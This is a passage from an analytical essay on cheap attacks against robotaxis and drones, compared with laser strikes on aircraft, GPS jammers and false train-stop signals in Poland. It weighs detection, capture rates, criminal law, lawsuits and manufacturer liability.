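*Life and Death in the Hands of the Drone*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that other wars should have warned Israel about small drones, since an industry was already selling defences against them. Many of those defences jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. According to a later report in The Jerusalem Post, Hamas also used drones connected to their operators by fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect. If that is correct, the defenders would have had to shoot those drones down or cut the cables.

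## Cheap attacks with long records

Few civilians share the stakes that armies and insurgents fight for, and robotaxis have been on city streets for less than ten years. Older forms of transport have longer records of cheap attacks by civilians. People shine laser pointers at aircraft, drive around with satellite navigation jammers, and have stopped Polish trains with a radio signal, all of which nearly anyone could afford to do.

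### Lasers aimed at aircraft

At night, a laser pointer can light up a cockpit more than a mile away and dazzle the pilots. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, publishes the number of laser incidents pilots report each year, and its *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026) gives the figure for 2025.

| Year | Reports | Year | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7,398 | 2021 | 9,723 |
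| 2017 | 6,754 | 2022 | 9,457 |
| 2018 | 5,663 | 2023 | 13,304 |
| 2019 | 6,136 | 2024 | 12,840 |
| 2020 | 6,852 | 2025 | 10,994 |

In 2012, Congress made aiming a laser at an aircraft a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The law had no visible effect on the number of reported incidents. *Laser incidents nearly double in 2015 to 7,703*, an article on a laser-safety website, puts that number at around 3,500 to 4,000 a year from 2010 to 2014. It rose to 7,346 in 2015, according to the FAA's revised figures. The same website's *Laser/aircraft illumination statistics* cites an FAA manager who attributed about half of that rise to pilots' greater awareness that they should report lasers. The other half would still mean that people aimed lasers at aircraft roughly 40 per cent more often than the year before. The law may have prevented a larger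 increase, but we can't tell from the counts alone.

Cheaper lasers may be part of the explanation. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, says that lasers have become less expensive and easier to buy. FAA officials and aviation groups named cheap lasers and more powerful lasers among several possible causes of the increase. But the count fell by 17 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and a rise in laser prices seems unlikely to explain that. In 2020, passenger and cargo flights fell by 38 per cent, yet reports rose from 599 to 1,063 per million flights. Perhaps people stuck at home during the pandemic had more time to point lasers at aircraft. The flight figures appear to leave out police and rescue flights, which are common targets, so the rates are approximate.

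In 2008, Australian states severely limited the power and possession of laser pointers, but reports kept rising for four more years. Since 2015, Australia has had about as many reports per person as the United States. Most offenders presumably already owned a laser or could still get one.

#### Injuries and accidents

Pilots have reported 337 injuries from laser strikes since the FAA began keeping records in 2010. The total a year earlier was 328, according to the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Continue to be Dangerously High* (2025), which implies about nine injuries in 2025, or one for every 1,200 reports. The laser-safety website reports finding no documented case of permanent eye injury to a pilot and no laser-related aircraft accident up to January 2024, although pilots in eight countries have reported more than 137,000 incidents since 2004.

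A record without accidents is still statistically compatible with a rate of about one accident in 40,000 incidents. At the 2025 number of incidents, that rate would mean an accident in the United States roughly every four years, possibly involving an aircraft with hundreds of people on board.

The more common harm is disruption. Crews who had trouble seeing after take-off have returned to the airport, and police and rescue helicopters have broken off missions to look for the person with the laser. An attack could therefore harm someone waiting for a rescue helicopter more than it harms the pilot.

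#### The chance of getting caught

GAO counted what happened to offenders after the incidents reported between July 2016 and September 2020.

| Outcome | Number | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 27,000 | |
| Suspects identified | 232 | 0.86% |
| Civil penalties from the FAA | 70 | 0.26% |
| Federal prosecutions | 44 | 0.16% |
| Federal convictions | 40 | 0.15% |
| Federal prison sentences | 15 | 0.06% |

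The table leaves out state-court convictions, so the share of offenders punished is somewhat higher than the table shows. The expected penalty is still tiny. If all 15 prisoners had received the longest sentence, 51 months, the total would be less than a day in prison for each reported incident.

Arrests were about equally rare in earlier years, with 134 for 17,725 reports between 2005 and 2013, or 0.76 per cent. The 2012 law therefore raised the penalty while the chance of arrest stayed at about 1 per cent. That fits the belief, reported by Becker, that the probability of conviction deters more than the size of the punishment.

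The chance of being identified varies widely around this average, depending on the target. In the vast majority of cases with an identified suspect, the laser had hit a police or media aircraft. A helicopter can hover over the area and film the offender until officers arrive. Helicopters accounted for 10.5 per cent of reports in 2020. If they also accounted for 90 per cent of identified suspects, which is a guess, the chance of identification would be about 7 per cent for someone who targets a helicopter and 0.1 per cent for someone who targets an ordinary plane. A robotaxi also films its attacker, but it can't follow him when he leaves.

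Repeated attacks also raise an attacker's chance of being identified. At 0.86 per cent per incident, someone who aimed a laser at an aircraft every week would have about a 36 per cent chance of being identified within a year. This assumes that pilots report every incident and that each one carries the same independent risk.

### Jammers on the road

Gary Bojczak, a driver in New Jersey, kept a jammer, a device that drowns out radio signals, in his company pickup so that his employer couldn't track him by GPS. In August 2012, it interfered with equipment at Newark airport. According to *US man faces fine for disrupting airport satellite (Update)* (2013), the equipment improved the satellite signals that guide aircraft during approach, departure and movement on the ground. The equipment was still being tested, so the case is better evidence that a cheap jammer can interfere with airport equipment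 than that this one endangered passengers.

AVweb's *GPS Jammer Fined $32,000* says that such jammers cost "$68 and up" and that Bojczak lost his job. The headline rounds up the $31,875 fine that the FCC, the US communications regulator, proposed. CommLawBlog's *Justice for Jersey Jetway GPS Jammer* (2016) reports that he settled for $2,360 in four instalments, with the rest due only if he broke the jammer rules again within three years. Another New Jersey driver, who used a jammer near the same airport in a vehicle leased to his employer, agreed to pay $5,000, according to Inside Towers' *NJ Resident to Pay FCC $5,000 to Settle GPS Interference Case*.

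Bojczak wanted privacy from his boss, and the interference at the airport was a side effect. A calculation that starts with people who want to cause harm would leave him out, although losing its position signal affects a drone or delivery robot in the same way whatever the driver intended. Cheap devices with an everyday use can therefore do damage even when nobody has a motive for an attack.

Two settlements are not enough to calculate how often offenders are caught. A driver whose jammer disturbs only his own tracker, or a few passing phones, leaves nothing for the authorities to investigate. Bojczak happened to drive past sensitive equipment that engineers were testing. The FCC has also pursued suppliers. *Information About GPS Jamming*, a US government list of enforcement actions, includes a 2016 fine of $34.9 million against a Chinese manufacturer and online seller.

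Jamming by states should be considered separately from jamming by civilians. An army that jams satellite navigation to protect itself from drones can use powerful transmitters over a wide area and need not fear a fine. Signal loss on airliners near a war is therefore very little evidence of what civilians do with a $68 device.

People can also mistake one group for the other. US military pilots in the Middle East reported around 400 to 700 laser incidents a year between 2015 and 2017, and a military spokesman said many of them probably came from insurgents and terrorist organisations. According to the laser-safety website, the rate in the United States was very roughly ten times higher, and hardly anyone attributes those incidents to insurgents.

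### Radio signals that stopped Polish trains

Polish railways have an emergency signal called "radio-stop", which brakes every train tuned to the channel. It is meant to work quickly for anyone who sees danger on the line, so the analogue version is not encrypted and does not check who is sending it. According to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023), instructions for producing the signal were public, and people had misused it before.

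On the night of 25 August 2023, someone broadcast the signal in north-west Poland and delayed more than 20 services. Between the signals, the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin reportedly played over the railway's radios. Two days later, trains stopped near Białystok, at the other end of the country. Police arrested two men there the same day, aged 24 and 29, and prosecutors charged them with offences carrying up to eight years in prison. One was a police officer, and Polskie Radio's *Polish police fires officer suspected of unauthorised stopping of trains* (2023) reports that he lost his job and that a court ordered both men detained for three months.

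The disruption continued after the arrests. On 29 August, false signals stopped 25 trains in four regions, according to Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK*, so other people must have been sending them too. A deputy interior minister suspected an attempt to destabilise the country before an election. The Polish security website Niebezpiecznik thought pranks more likely and was surprised that nobody had used the method this way sooner, given the tension on the country's borders. If Niebezpiecznik was right, the attack was cheap and available for years before many people took an interest, and publicity may have done more than the low price to spread it.

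Poland's internal security agency, ABW (2025), announced the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had been using false signals to stop trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. Investigators took several months, with help from several other services, to catch him in the act. His case suggests that a single false signal is hard to trace, but that someone who keeps sending them from the same area eventually leaves enough evidence to be caught.

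ABW said the Wrocław man had risked a large-scale disaster. The head of the rail network said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that controllers immediately check with the driver whether the signal is genuine, and that trains continue within minutes if it isn't. The accident figures for 2024, when the Wrocław man was active, fit his account better than ABW's. UTK, the Polish rail regulator, recorded 163 deaths that year, all at level crossings or in accidents between people and moving trains. None resulted from a collision between trains or a derailment, the disasters a false stop would be most likely to cause.

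The remedy is to replace analogue radios with digital ones. The infrastructure ministry says the network operator has been under orders since November 2023 to solve the problem as quickly as possible (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). But the Wrocław man was still trying to stop trains in April 2025. The repair has been slow, as it was for the unencrypted drone video in Iraq.

### Rates when price is no barrier

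If every laser report in 2025 came from a different person, about one American in 31,000 aimed a laser at an aircraft that year. Repeat offenders would make the true share smaller, while unreported incidents would make it larger. Far fewer people sent false train signals, although that was also cheap. Convenience probably explains the difference better than price does. A laser pointer needs no preparation and can be used from the owner's garden, whereas sending the radio signal takes some reading and the right equipment.

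The rate of laser incidents is a poor guide to how often other attacks happen. In a city of about 700,000 people, such as Denver, it would predict around 23 incidents a year, but the man who used cones and eggs was responsible for more than that there in ten weeks.

The capture figures are more useful because they replace an invented number with a measured one. If the chance of capture in the earlier example falls from 5 per cent to the 0.86 per cent of the laser record, the success rate needed to make a $5 attack worthwhile falls from 51 to about 10 per cent. Many more unreliable attacks would then be worthwhile for a rational attacker. A randomly chosen pattern for hiding a traffic sign, with a success rate of 6.67 per cent, would still fall just short.

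The laser figure is probably too low for attacks on robotaxis, but it could be about right for a sticker placed on a sign at night.

### Pilots, controllers and machines

The low rate of serious harm is harder to apply to autonomous machines, because people kept many of the errors from causing harm. A dazzled pilot knows what has happened and can look away, abandon a landing or, on an airliner, hand over to a colleague. If crews often have to do this, the danger is greater than the accident record suggests. For example, if one laser incident in a thousand would have ended in a crash without the crew's intervention, pilots would have prevented about 137 crashes, none of which would appear in the accident statistics.

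Polish trains had similar protection, because a controller could contact the driver and the signalling system is designed to keep other trains away from a stopped one. A robotaxi can contact remote staff for help, but nobody clears the road behind it when it brakes.

In other respects the car is safer, because it can stop within seconds, which an aircraft in flight cannot, and a crash would usually involve a handful of people instead of hundreds. For crude attacks that the car can detect, such as a lamp pointed at a camera, the laser record may overstate the danger to life, though not the number of forced stops.

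Attacks that hide something give the car's software no sign that anything is wrong. A pilot can see the laser and a train driver can ask whether the stop signal was real, but a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will keep driving. A drone receiving false satellite signals has the same problem if it cannot check its position independently. A jammed drone, by contrast, loses the signal, and its software can treat that as a reason to land.

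## Detection, prosecution and liability

"Detectability" can refer to how easily an attack is noticed or how easily the attacker is identified. A car that misses a stop sign because of a sticker may give no warning, but someone can still find the sticker, and the police can still look for whoever put it up. A stop sign knocked over at night is easy to notice, but it may be impossible to find out who did it. Chakraborty and Chen's stealth score measures how hard the set-up is to notice, while Nassi's team was concerned with whether the attacker stays anonymous. In the attacker's rule, noticing an attack lowers the expected benefit by limiting the number of vehicles it can affect, while identifying the attacker raises q, the chance of capture.

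### Stickers, lasers and cones

A sticker can stay up for a long time because it doesn't bother human drivers. Even someone who finds it odd may not report it to the city.

An operator with a detailed map could find some stickers that fool a car's camera by comparing the camera's detections with the map. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction and the camera detects none, the software can flag the difference for a person to check. The same comparison would expose a false sign that isn't on the map. Roadworks and fallen signs would cause many false alarms, and a car without such a map couldn't make the comparison.

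Identifying the person is harder, because the attacker has usually left before the first car misreads the sign. Suppose it takes two minutes to put up a sticker and a robotaxi passes every ten minutes on average. The chance that one passes during those two minutes is about 18 per cent, and its cameras would still have to capture a recognisable face or a number plate. Robotaxi recordings could also help establish when the sticker went up. If one car filmed a clean sign at 2:10 and the next filmed a sticker at 2:20, the police would have only ten minutes of footage to check from each nearby security camera. On a road where robotaxis are rare, the gap between recordings could be days.

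Projectors and lasers leave nothing behind, so an operator may learn only that a car braked for no obvious reason. A recording of the sensor data could show that someone jammed a lidar. During the attack, the attacker has to be within about ten metres of the car with an ordinary projector, or a hundred with the most advanced laser system, so the car's cameras may well film the equipment. Somebody then has to realise that the braking was caused deliberately, find the right footage and identify the person in it. Fewer than 1 per cent of laser strikes on aircraft lead to an identified suspect, although a pilot usually has a much poorer view of the attacker than a robotaxi would.

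People who attack a robotaxi with cones or their hands do so in full view of its cameras, and the operator usually knows at once. The footage can also help police, as in the 2024 tyre slashings in San Francisco. KQED reports that police first arrested the suspect on 26 June, after she allegedly slashed the tyres of an overdue rental car and of the tow truck that came to collect it. Police then linked her to three attacks on Waymos, and she left custody two days later without having to post bail. Police arrested her again on 3 July, after linking her to 17 more attacks across five neighbourhoods.

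The district attorney said the robotaxis' cameras had caught the woman accused of the attacks. But the first arrest followed an unrelated dispute, so the footage may have been more useful for linking the attacks than for finding the suspect. Linking attacks is still valuable if a few people commit a large share of them, because it can turn a minor case into a serious one. The woman pleaded not guilty, and a judge kept her in custody as a possible risk to the public.

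The operator owns the cameras, so the police often depend on it to report attacks. Waymo reported only seven of the 30 incidents in Denver. An operator may not want to spend staff time reporting minor attacks such as thrown eggs, or to publicize how often people attack its cars. Passengers and passers-by may also object if a taxi fleet becomes a permanent source of police video. Handing over recordings of particular attacks would raise fewer privacy concerns than giving the police general access, but it wouldn't help them find attacks that the operator had missed.

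### Crimes that already apply

Prosecutors can usually charge an attacker without explaining how a neural network works. According to the OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024), the woman accused of slashing the robotaxis' tyres faced 17 counts of vandalism, each for damage of more than $400. The same charge would apply if the cars had human drivers.

Vandalism charges are hard to apply to attacks that stop a car without damaging it. A cone on the bonnet may leave no mark, and Denver prosecutors first gave the absence of damage as their reason for not charging the man with the eggs. A sticker on a stop sign is easier to prosecute because nobody has a right to alter the sign, whether or not a car misreads it. But a charge based only on damage to the sign would not account for the danger to road users.

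British law has an offence that deals directly with the danger these attacks create. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, reviewed interference with self-driving vehicles for the UK government. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), their report, concludes that most conceivable forms of interference are already crimes. The table shows how this applies to attacks like those in the experiments and on the streets.

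| Act | Likely offence in England and Wales |
|---|---|
| Trapping a car with cones | obstructing the highway |
| Spray-painting a sensor | damaging a vehicle |
| Altering a road sign so that cars may crash | causing danger to road users |
| Breaking into the car's computer | unauthorised access to a computer |
| Lifting a delivery robot onto a bus shelter | apparently none in 2022 |

The offence of taking a vehicle without consent didn't cover vehicles that can only be controlled from outside, so the Law Commissions recommended extending it to all motor vehicles.

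The offence of causing danger to road users covers anyone who intentionally interferes with roads, vehicles or traffic equipment, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, in a way that a reasonable person would find obviously dangerous. It fits the removal of a stop sign better than a disguised patch, because a driver who can still read the sign may see no danger in a few stickers. A court might therefore have to decide how much a reasonable person knows about recognition models. An attacker who had computed the pattern to cause a crash would have trouble claiming that the danger wasn't obvious.

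The Law Commissions also proposed an aggravated version of this offence for interference that leads a self-driving vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone. Prosecutors could already charge manslaughter after a death, but they noted that critics object to one form of manslaughter in these circumstances and that the other has uncertain boundaries. The Law Commissions proposed no aggravated offence for Scotland, where the offence of culpable and reckless conduct covers such interference and culpable homicide can cover a death.

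Parliament enacted a narrower change in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Tampering with a vehicle's brakes "or other part of its mechanism" had long been a crime, but it wasn't clear whether "mechanism" included software and sensors. The Act extends the term to equipment in or on the vehicle that allows or helps anyone or anything other than a person inside to control its motion, and to the software and data stored in that equipment. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, the change took effect on 1 January 2026.

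The new definition doesn't name sensors, although the Law Commissions had suggested it should, but a lidar that guides the car presumably facilitates control of its motion. Painting over the lidar would then be tampering. It is less clear whether shining a laser at it from the pavement counts. Putting a sticker on a road sign almost certainly doesn't count, because the attacker never touches the vehicle.

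The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* seems not to include the proposed aggravated offence. Its chapter on offences has four sections, on use without a driver or licensed oversight, dangerous use, tampering and unsuitable parts, and none has a title that matches the proposal. Someone whose sticker causes a death can still face a manslaughter charge, with the difficulties that the Law Commissions described.

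Lawmakers can also intervene before an attack by banning the tools. A California law that took effect in 2026 makes it a crime to possess a signal extender or a device for programming or copying keys with intent to commit burglary. The California Highway Patrol says the maximum penalty is six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Equipment for tracking and spoofing a lidar has few everyday uses, so a similar law could cover it. Such a law would do little about attacks that need only a printer or a cone, because the police would have to prove how the owner of an ordinary object meant to use it.

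### Is deceiving a sensor hacking?

The penalty for an attack may depend on whether it counts as hacking. In Britain, an unauthorised act in relation to a computer can carry a life sentence if it creates a risk of serious harm to people by disrupting transport. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 allows up to 20 years in prison for repeated offences or offences that threaten death or injury.

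*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examines whether US law covers attacks on recognition models. Lawyers wrote it with computer scientists, three of whom had worked on the stop-sign stickers. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, the founder of a driverless-car company learns from an engineer how to deface stop signs so that cars don't stop. He suspends his own fleet and defaces the signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign, and someone is hurt in the collision.

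The law would almost certainly protect the car's computer, since courts have extended it even to mobile phones. Prosecutors would have to show that the founder knowingly transmitted "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally caused damage to the computer without authorisation. They would also have to show a sufficiently serious result, such as at least $5,000 in losses, an injury or a threat to public safety.

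The argument for liability is that the altered sign sent information to the car and endangered the public. The law would almost certainly apply if the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's computer. Courts have also read "transmission" broadly when safety was at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, a man used a radio signal to jam a dispatch station that served the police and an emergency call centre, and the court treated the signal as a transmission under the law.

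On the other hand, the founder didn't get past any security measure. The camera took in the scene in front of it, as its makers intended. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler discovered that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a particular order made it declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but refused to call him a hacker, because he hadn't circumvented anything. Calo and colleagues also think it is a stretch to compare a small change in the visible world to flooding a computer with messages until it stops working.

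They don't settle the question, and their account covers only the cases available in 2018. The arguments seem stronger for lasers and false navigation signals than for stickers. A laser or false signal resembles the radio signal in *Mitra* because the attacker sends the machine something that has no place in ordinary traffic. A sticker only changes what the camera sees. If that counts as transmitting information, it is hard to explain why a cone or a pedestrian stepping in front of a robotaxi doesn't count too, and few people would want to treat that pedestrian as a hacker.

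Calo and colleagues raise a similar problem with make-up designed to defeat facial recognition. A court that has ruled that deceiving a car's camera is hacking may find it hard to treat someone who hides from an airport camera differently. Physical harm doesn't reliably separate the two cases, since the law doesn't always require it for attacks on government computers. The law also punishes attempts, which raises the question of whether a person who defaces a stop sign attempts to attack every car that passes, including those with human drivers.

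A broad reading of the law could also discourage the research that finds these weaknesses, because the law has no exception for security testing and allows companies to sue as well as prosecutors to bring charges. The San Francisco case did not raise this problem, since slashing a tyre can be prosecuted without treating it as hacking. SC Media, reporting on a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes attacks on machine learning as varying widely in how illegal they might be.

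Whether the hacking law covers deceiving a sensor probably matters less than it seems when an attack causes a crash, because prosecutors can bring other charges. It matters more when an attack stops cars without damaging them. The operator might then be able to sue under that law for its losses, if they reach $5,000 and a court accepts that the law applies.

### Suing the attacker

Operators can also sue vandals under ordinary law. Waymo's two suits in 2024 were its first over damaged vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Is Suing 2 Alleged Vandals For Over $270,000 In Damages*. Dodds's *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis* reports the sums Waymo sought.

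| Alleged attack | Compensation claimed | Punitive damages claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Slashed tyres on 19 cars | about $22,000 | $66,000 |
| Deliberate ramming | about $46,000 | $137,000 |

In each case, Waymo asked for punitive damages of about three times its loss, which brought the total claim to about four times the loss. One reason for asking for more than the loss is that most attackers never have to pay. If one attacker in four is caught and pays four times the damage, attackers as a group pay for all the harm they do. At the laser record's identification rate of 0.86 per cent, the attacker who is caught would have to pay about 116 times the damage, or some $134,000 for a single car with slashed tyres.

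Waymo also wanted the driver in the ramming case to delete a social media post, viewed 352 times, that blamed its car for the collision. The company told the court that it was particularly sensitive to criticism of its safety because it depends on attracting new customers. This supports the idea that an attacker with a grudge could hurt an operator more by making its cars look dangerous than by damaging them.

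Winning a judgment doesn't guarantee payment. When Waymo sued the woman accused of slashing its cars' tyres, she was in jail, and the civil documents listed no lawyer for her. Her public defender said she was "in need of help and not jail". Even people with steady jobs could struggle to pay for a robotaxi they had destroyed. Fortune (2025) cites analysts' estimates that the models burned in Los Angeles cost $150,000 to $200,000 each.

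### Paying the victim

A pedestrian injured because of an altered sign can't sue an unidentified attacker, but in Britain the victim can claim compensation without waiting for the attacker to be found. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays for injury or damage that the vehicle causes while driving itself, and the victim doesn't have to prove fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone else who would be liable to the victim, possibly the attacker or the manufacturer.

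This gives insurers a reason to investigate. An insurer that finds a computed pattern on a sign has, at least in principle, someone to pursue and an explanation for a crash that might otherwise look like ordinary bad driving. But the evidence could be hard to keep. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended storing data for 39 months, but mainly basic data showing where the vehicle was and whether it was driving itself, which wouldn't reveal a sticker. An insurer would need the camera images soon enough to examine the sign before someone replaces it.

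A national fund covers the victims of ordinary uninsured cars, but in 2022 it didn't cover claims under the 2018 act for uninsured vehicles. The Law Commissions asked the government to give people making those claims equivalent protection.

An insurer that can't find the attacker, or finds one with no money, is likely to consider a claim against the manufacturer next. The insurer would have to show that the car was defective. The Law Commissions acknowledged that British product liability law is difficult to apply to new technology, and they expected it to play only a limited role in regulating self-driving vehicles.

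### When the maker could have foreseen the attack

A manufacturer may argue that the attacker caused the crash and that no car can withstand every form of sabotage. This is partly reasonable, since the Law Commissions accepted that some events, such as a meteor strike or a plane landing on a motorway, are too unlikely for designers to consider. Altered stop signs are harder to dismiss as too unlikely, because researchers have published attacks on them since 2017. A company warned privately about its own car, like the maker of the vulnerable model that Wang and colleagues tested, would find it even harder to claim surprise.

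A manufacturer may be able to foresee an attack without being able to prevent it. The most effective patch detector in Ma and colleagues' tests made the model miss nearly all genuine signs. A manufacturer could use that result to argue that no reasonable defence existed. The injured person might reply that the car could have compared the camera's output with a map or slowed down at a junction where the two disagreed. The case would probably depend more on whether a safer design was available when the company built the car than on how clever the attack was.

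The Utah Legislature's bill *Autonomous Systems Amendments* (2026) provides a defence for makers that meet certain state-of-the-art standards, and it changes the test for a defect to take account of reasonable alternative technology available at the time of manufacture. It caps compensation for pain, disfigurement and other non-economic losses at $1 million, except in claims for wrongful death, and bars punitive damages in cases about vehicles that drive themselves without relying on a human. For claims under a separate section on driverless operation, it caps the total at $100,000, including costs and fees. The liability limits and the new defence would expire in July 2030.

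Such caps can weaken the incentive to pay for defences. Suppose an attack would injure one person, causing $1 million in lost earnings and medical bills and $4 million in pain and suffering. Without a cap, a defence that costs $3 million and is sure to prevent the injury saves the company $5 million in damages. With non-economic losses capped at $1 million, it saves only $2 million, and a company that considered only court awards wouldn't buy it. A real company would also consider its reputation and its permits. Cruise's losses after its car dragged a pedestrian were far larger than any award in this example.

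Regulators can require precautions before anyone is injured. The US hacking law doesn't make a company liable for selling a product with security flaws, but the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that didn't adequately protect personal data. Calo and colleagues suggest that it could also treat poor resistance to known attacks on recognition models as an unfair practice. They also warn courts against calling these attacks hacking, and they recognise that this is in tension with wanting companies to prepare for them. They suggest that the commission could resolve this by creating a separate category, which would put a duty on manufacturers without exposing researchers to prosecution.

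The Law Commissions proposed a more serious charge for a company or senior manager that misled safety regulators by concealing a problem, if someone was then killed or seriously injured in the type of incident that the problem made more likely. In their example, a company suppresses test results showing that its sensors perform badly at night, and a car then hits a tree in the dark. A company that hid evidence of its cars missing altered stop signs could face the same charge if one of them later ran such a sign and killed or seriously injured someone. The charge would be less likely to apply if the crash resulted from an attack on a different sensor.

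SB 1246, a 2026 California bill that addresses the consequences of a forced stop, would set requirements for remote staff, local technicians, manual override systems and emergency procedures. Violations would lead to civil penalties but wouldn't be crimes (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, 2026). According to Conklin's *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026), existing law doesn't require companies to send anyone when their vehicles obstruct traffic, so local emergency crews may have to deal with the vehicles. The bill was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly on 19 August 2026.

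The bill addresses stalled vehicles in general, but it could also make cones less effective. If a technician arrives in ten minutes instead of an hour, the same prank takes a car out of service for a sixth of the time. The company would have the same incentive to respond quickly whether a prankster, a power cut or a software fault had stopped the car, which is useful because the cause is often unclear at first.

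### Whom liability deters

Some attackers have a lot to lose in court. In the earlier invented example, the expected penalty was $250. If the attacker also has $50,000 in savings and property, and would lose all of it in a successful suit, the 5 per cent chance of capture adds $2,500 to the expected loss, five times what success was worth. An activist with a home and a career might decide to protest in some other way, or at least to use a cone instead of a hammer.

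Lawsuits deter attacks only if operators are willing to sue. Waymo had operated for years before it filed its first two suits, and an activist who knows this may not expect to be sued even if the cameras record everything. Suing protesters over a harmless cone could also bring their cause more attention than the cone did. Operators may therefore sue only people who cause expensive damage and leave pranks largely to the police.

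An attacker with no assets has no more to lose from a claim for $88,000 than from one for $22,000. Criminal penalties can still deter this person, but only if they think about the consequences beforehand. Someone who attacks 20 cars in a few days, in front of the cars' cameras, may not be weighing the consequences, in which case a larger penalty would not deter them. Custody or treatment may prevent more attacks by such a person than a civil judgment would.

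Civil liability hardly affects an insurgent in another country, who is beyond the court's reach. A state may have assets abroad, but a victim would have to prove its involvement, and a sticker or a laser provides little evidence of who ordered its use. If the attacker remains unknown, the size of the possible award makes no difference.

Making manufacturers liable doesn't deter these attackers, because the manufacturer pays for the damage. It can still reduce the number of successful attacks by giving the company a reason to pay for maps, additional sensors, faster recovery crews or a software update. In the attacker's rule, these measures lower p and B, while lawsuits against attackers and prosecutions raise q and L. A car that checks its camera against a map is harder for both teenagers and insurgents to fool, even if the company can't identify them.

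The company pays for these defences, and its passengers probably do too through higher fares, although neither did anything wrong. Full liability could also encourage excessive caution. A company that pays for every collision but not for the traffic jam behind a stopped car may program its cars to stop at the slightest doubt, which would make forced stops easier to cause. Penalties for blocking the road, like those in the California bill, would make the company bear some of the cost of those stops.
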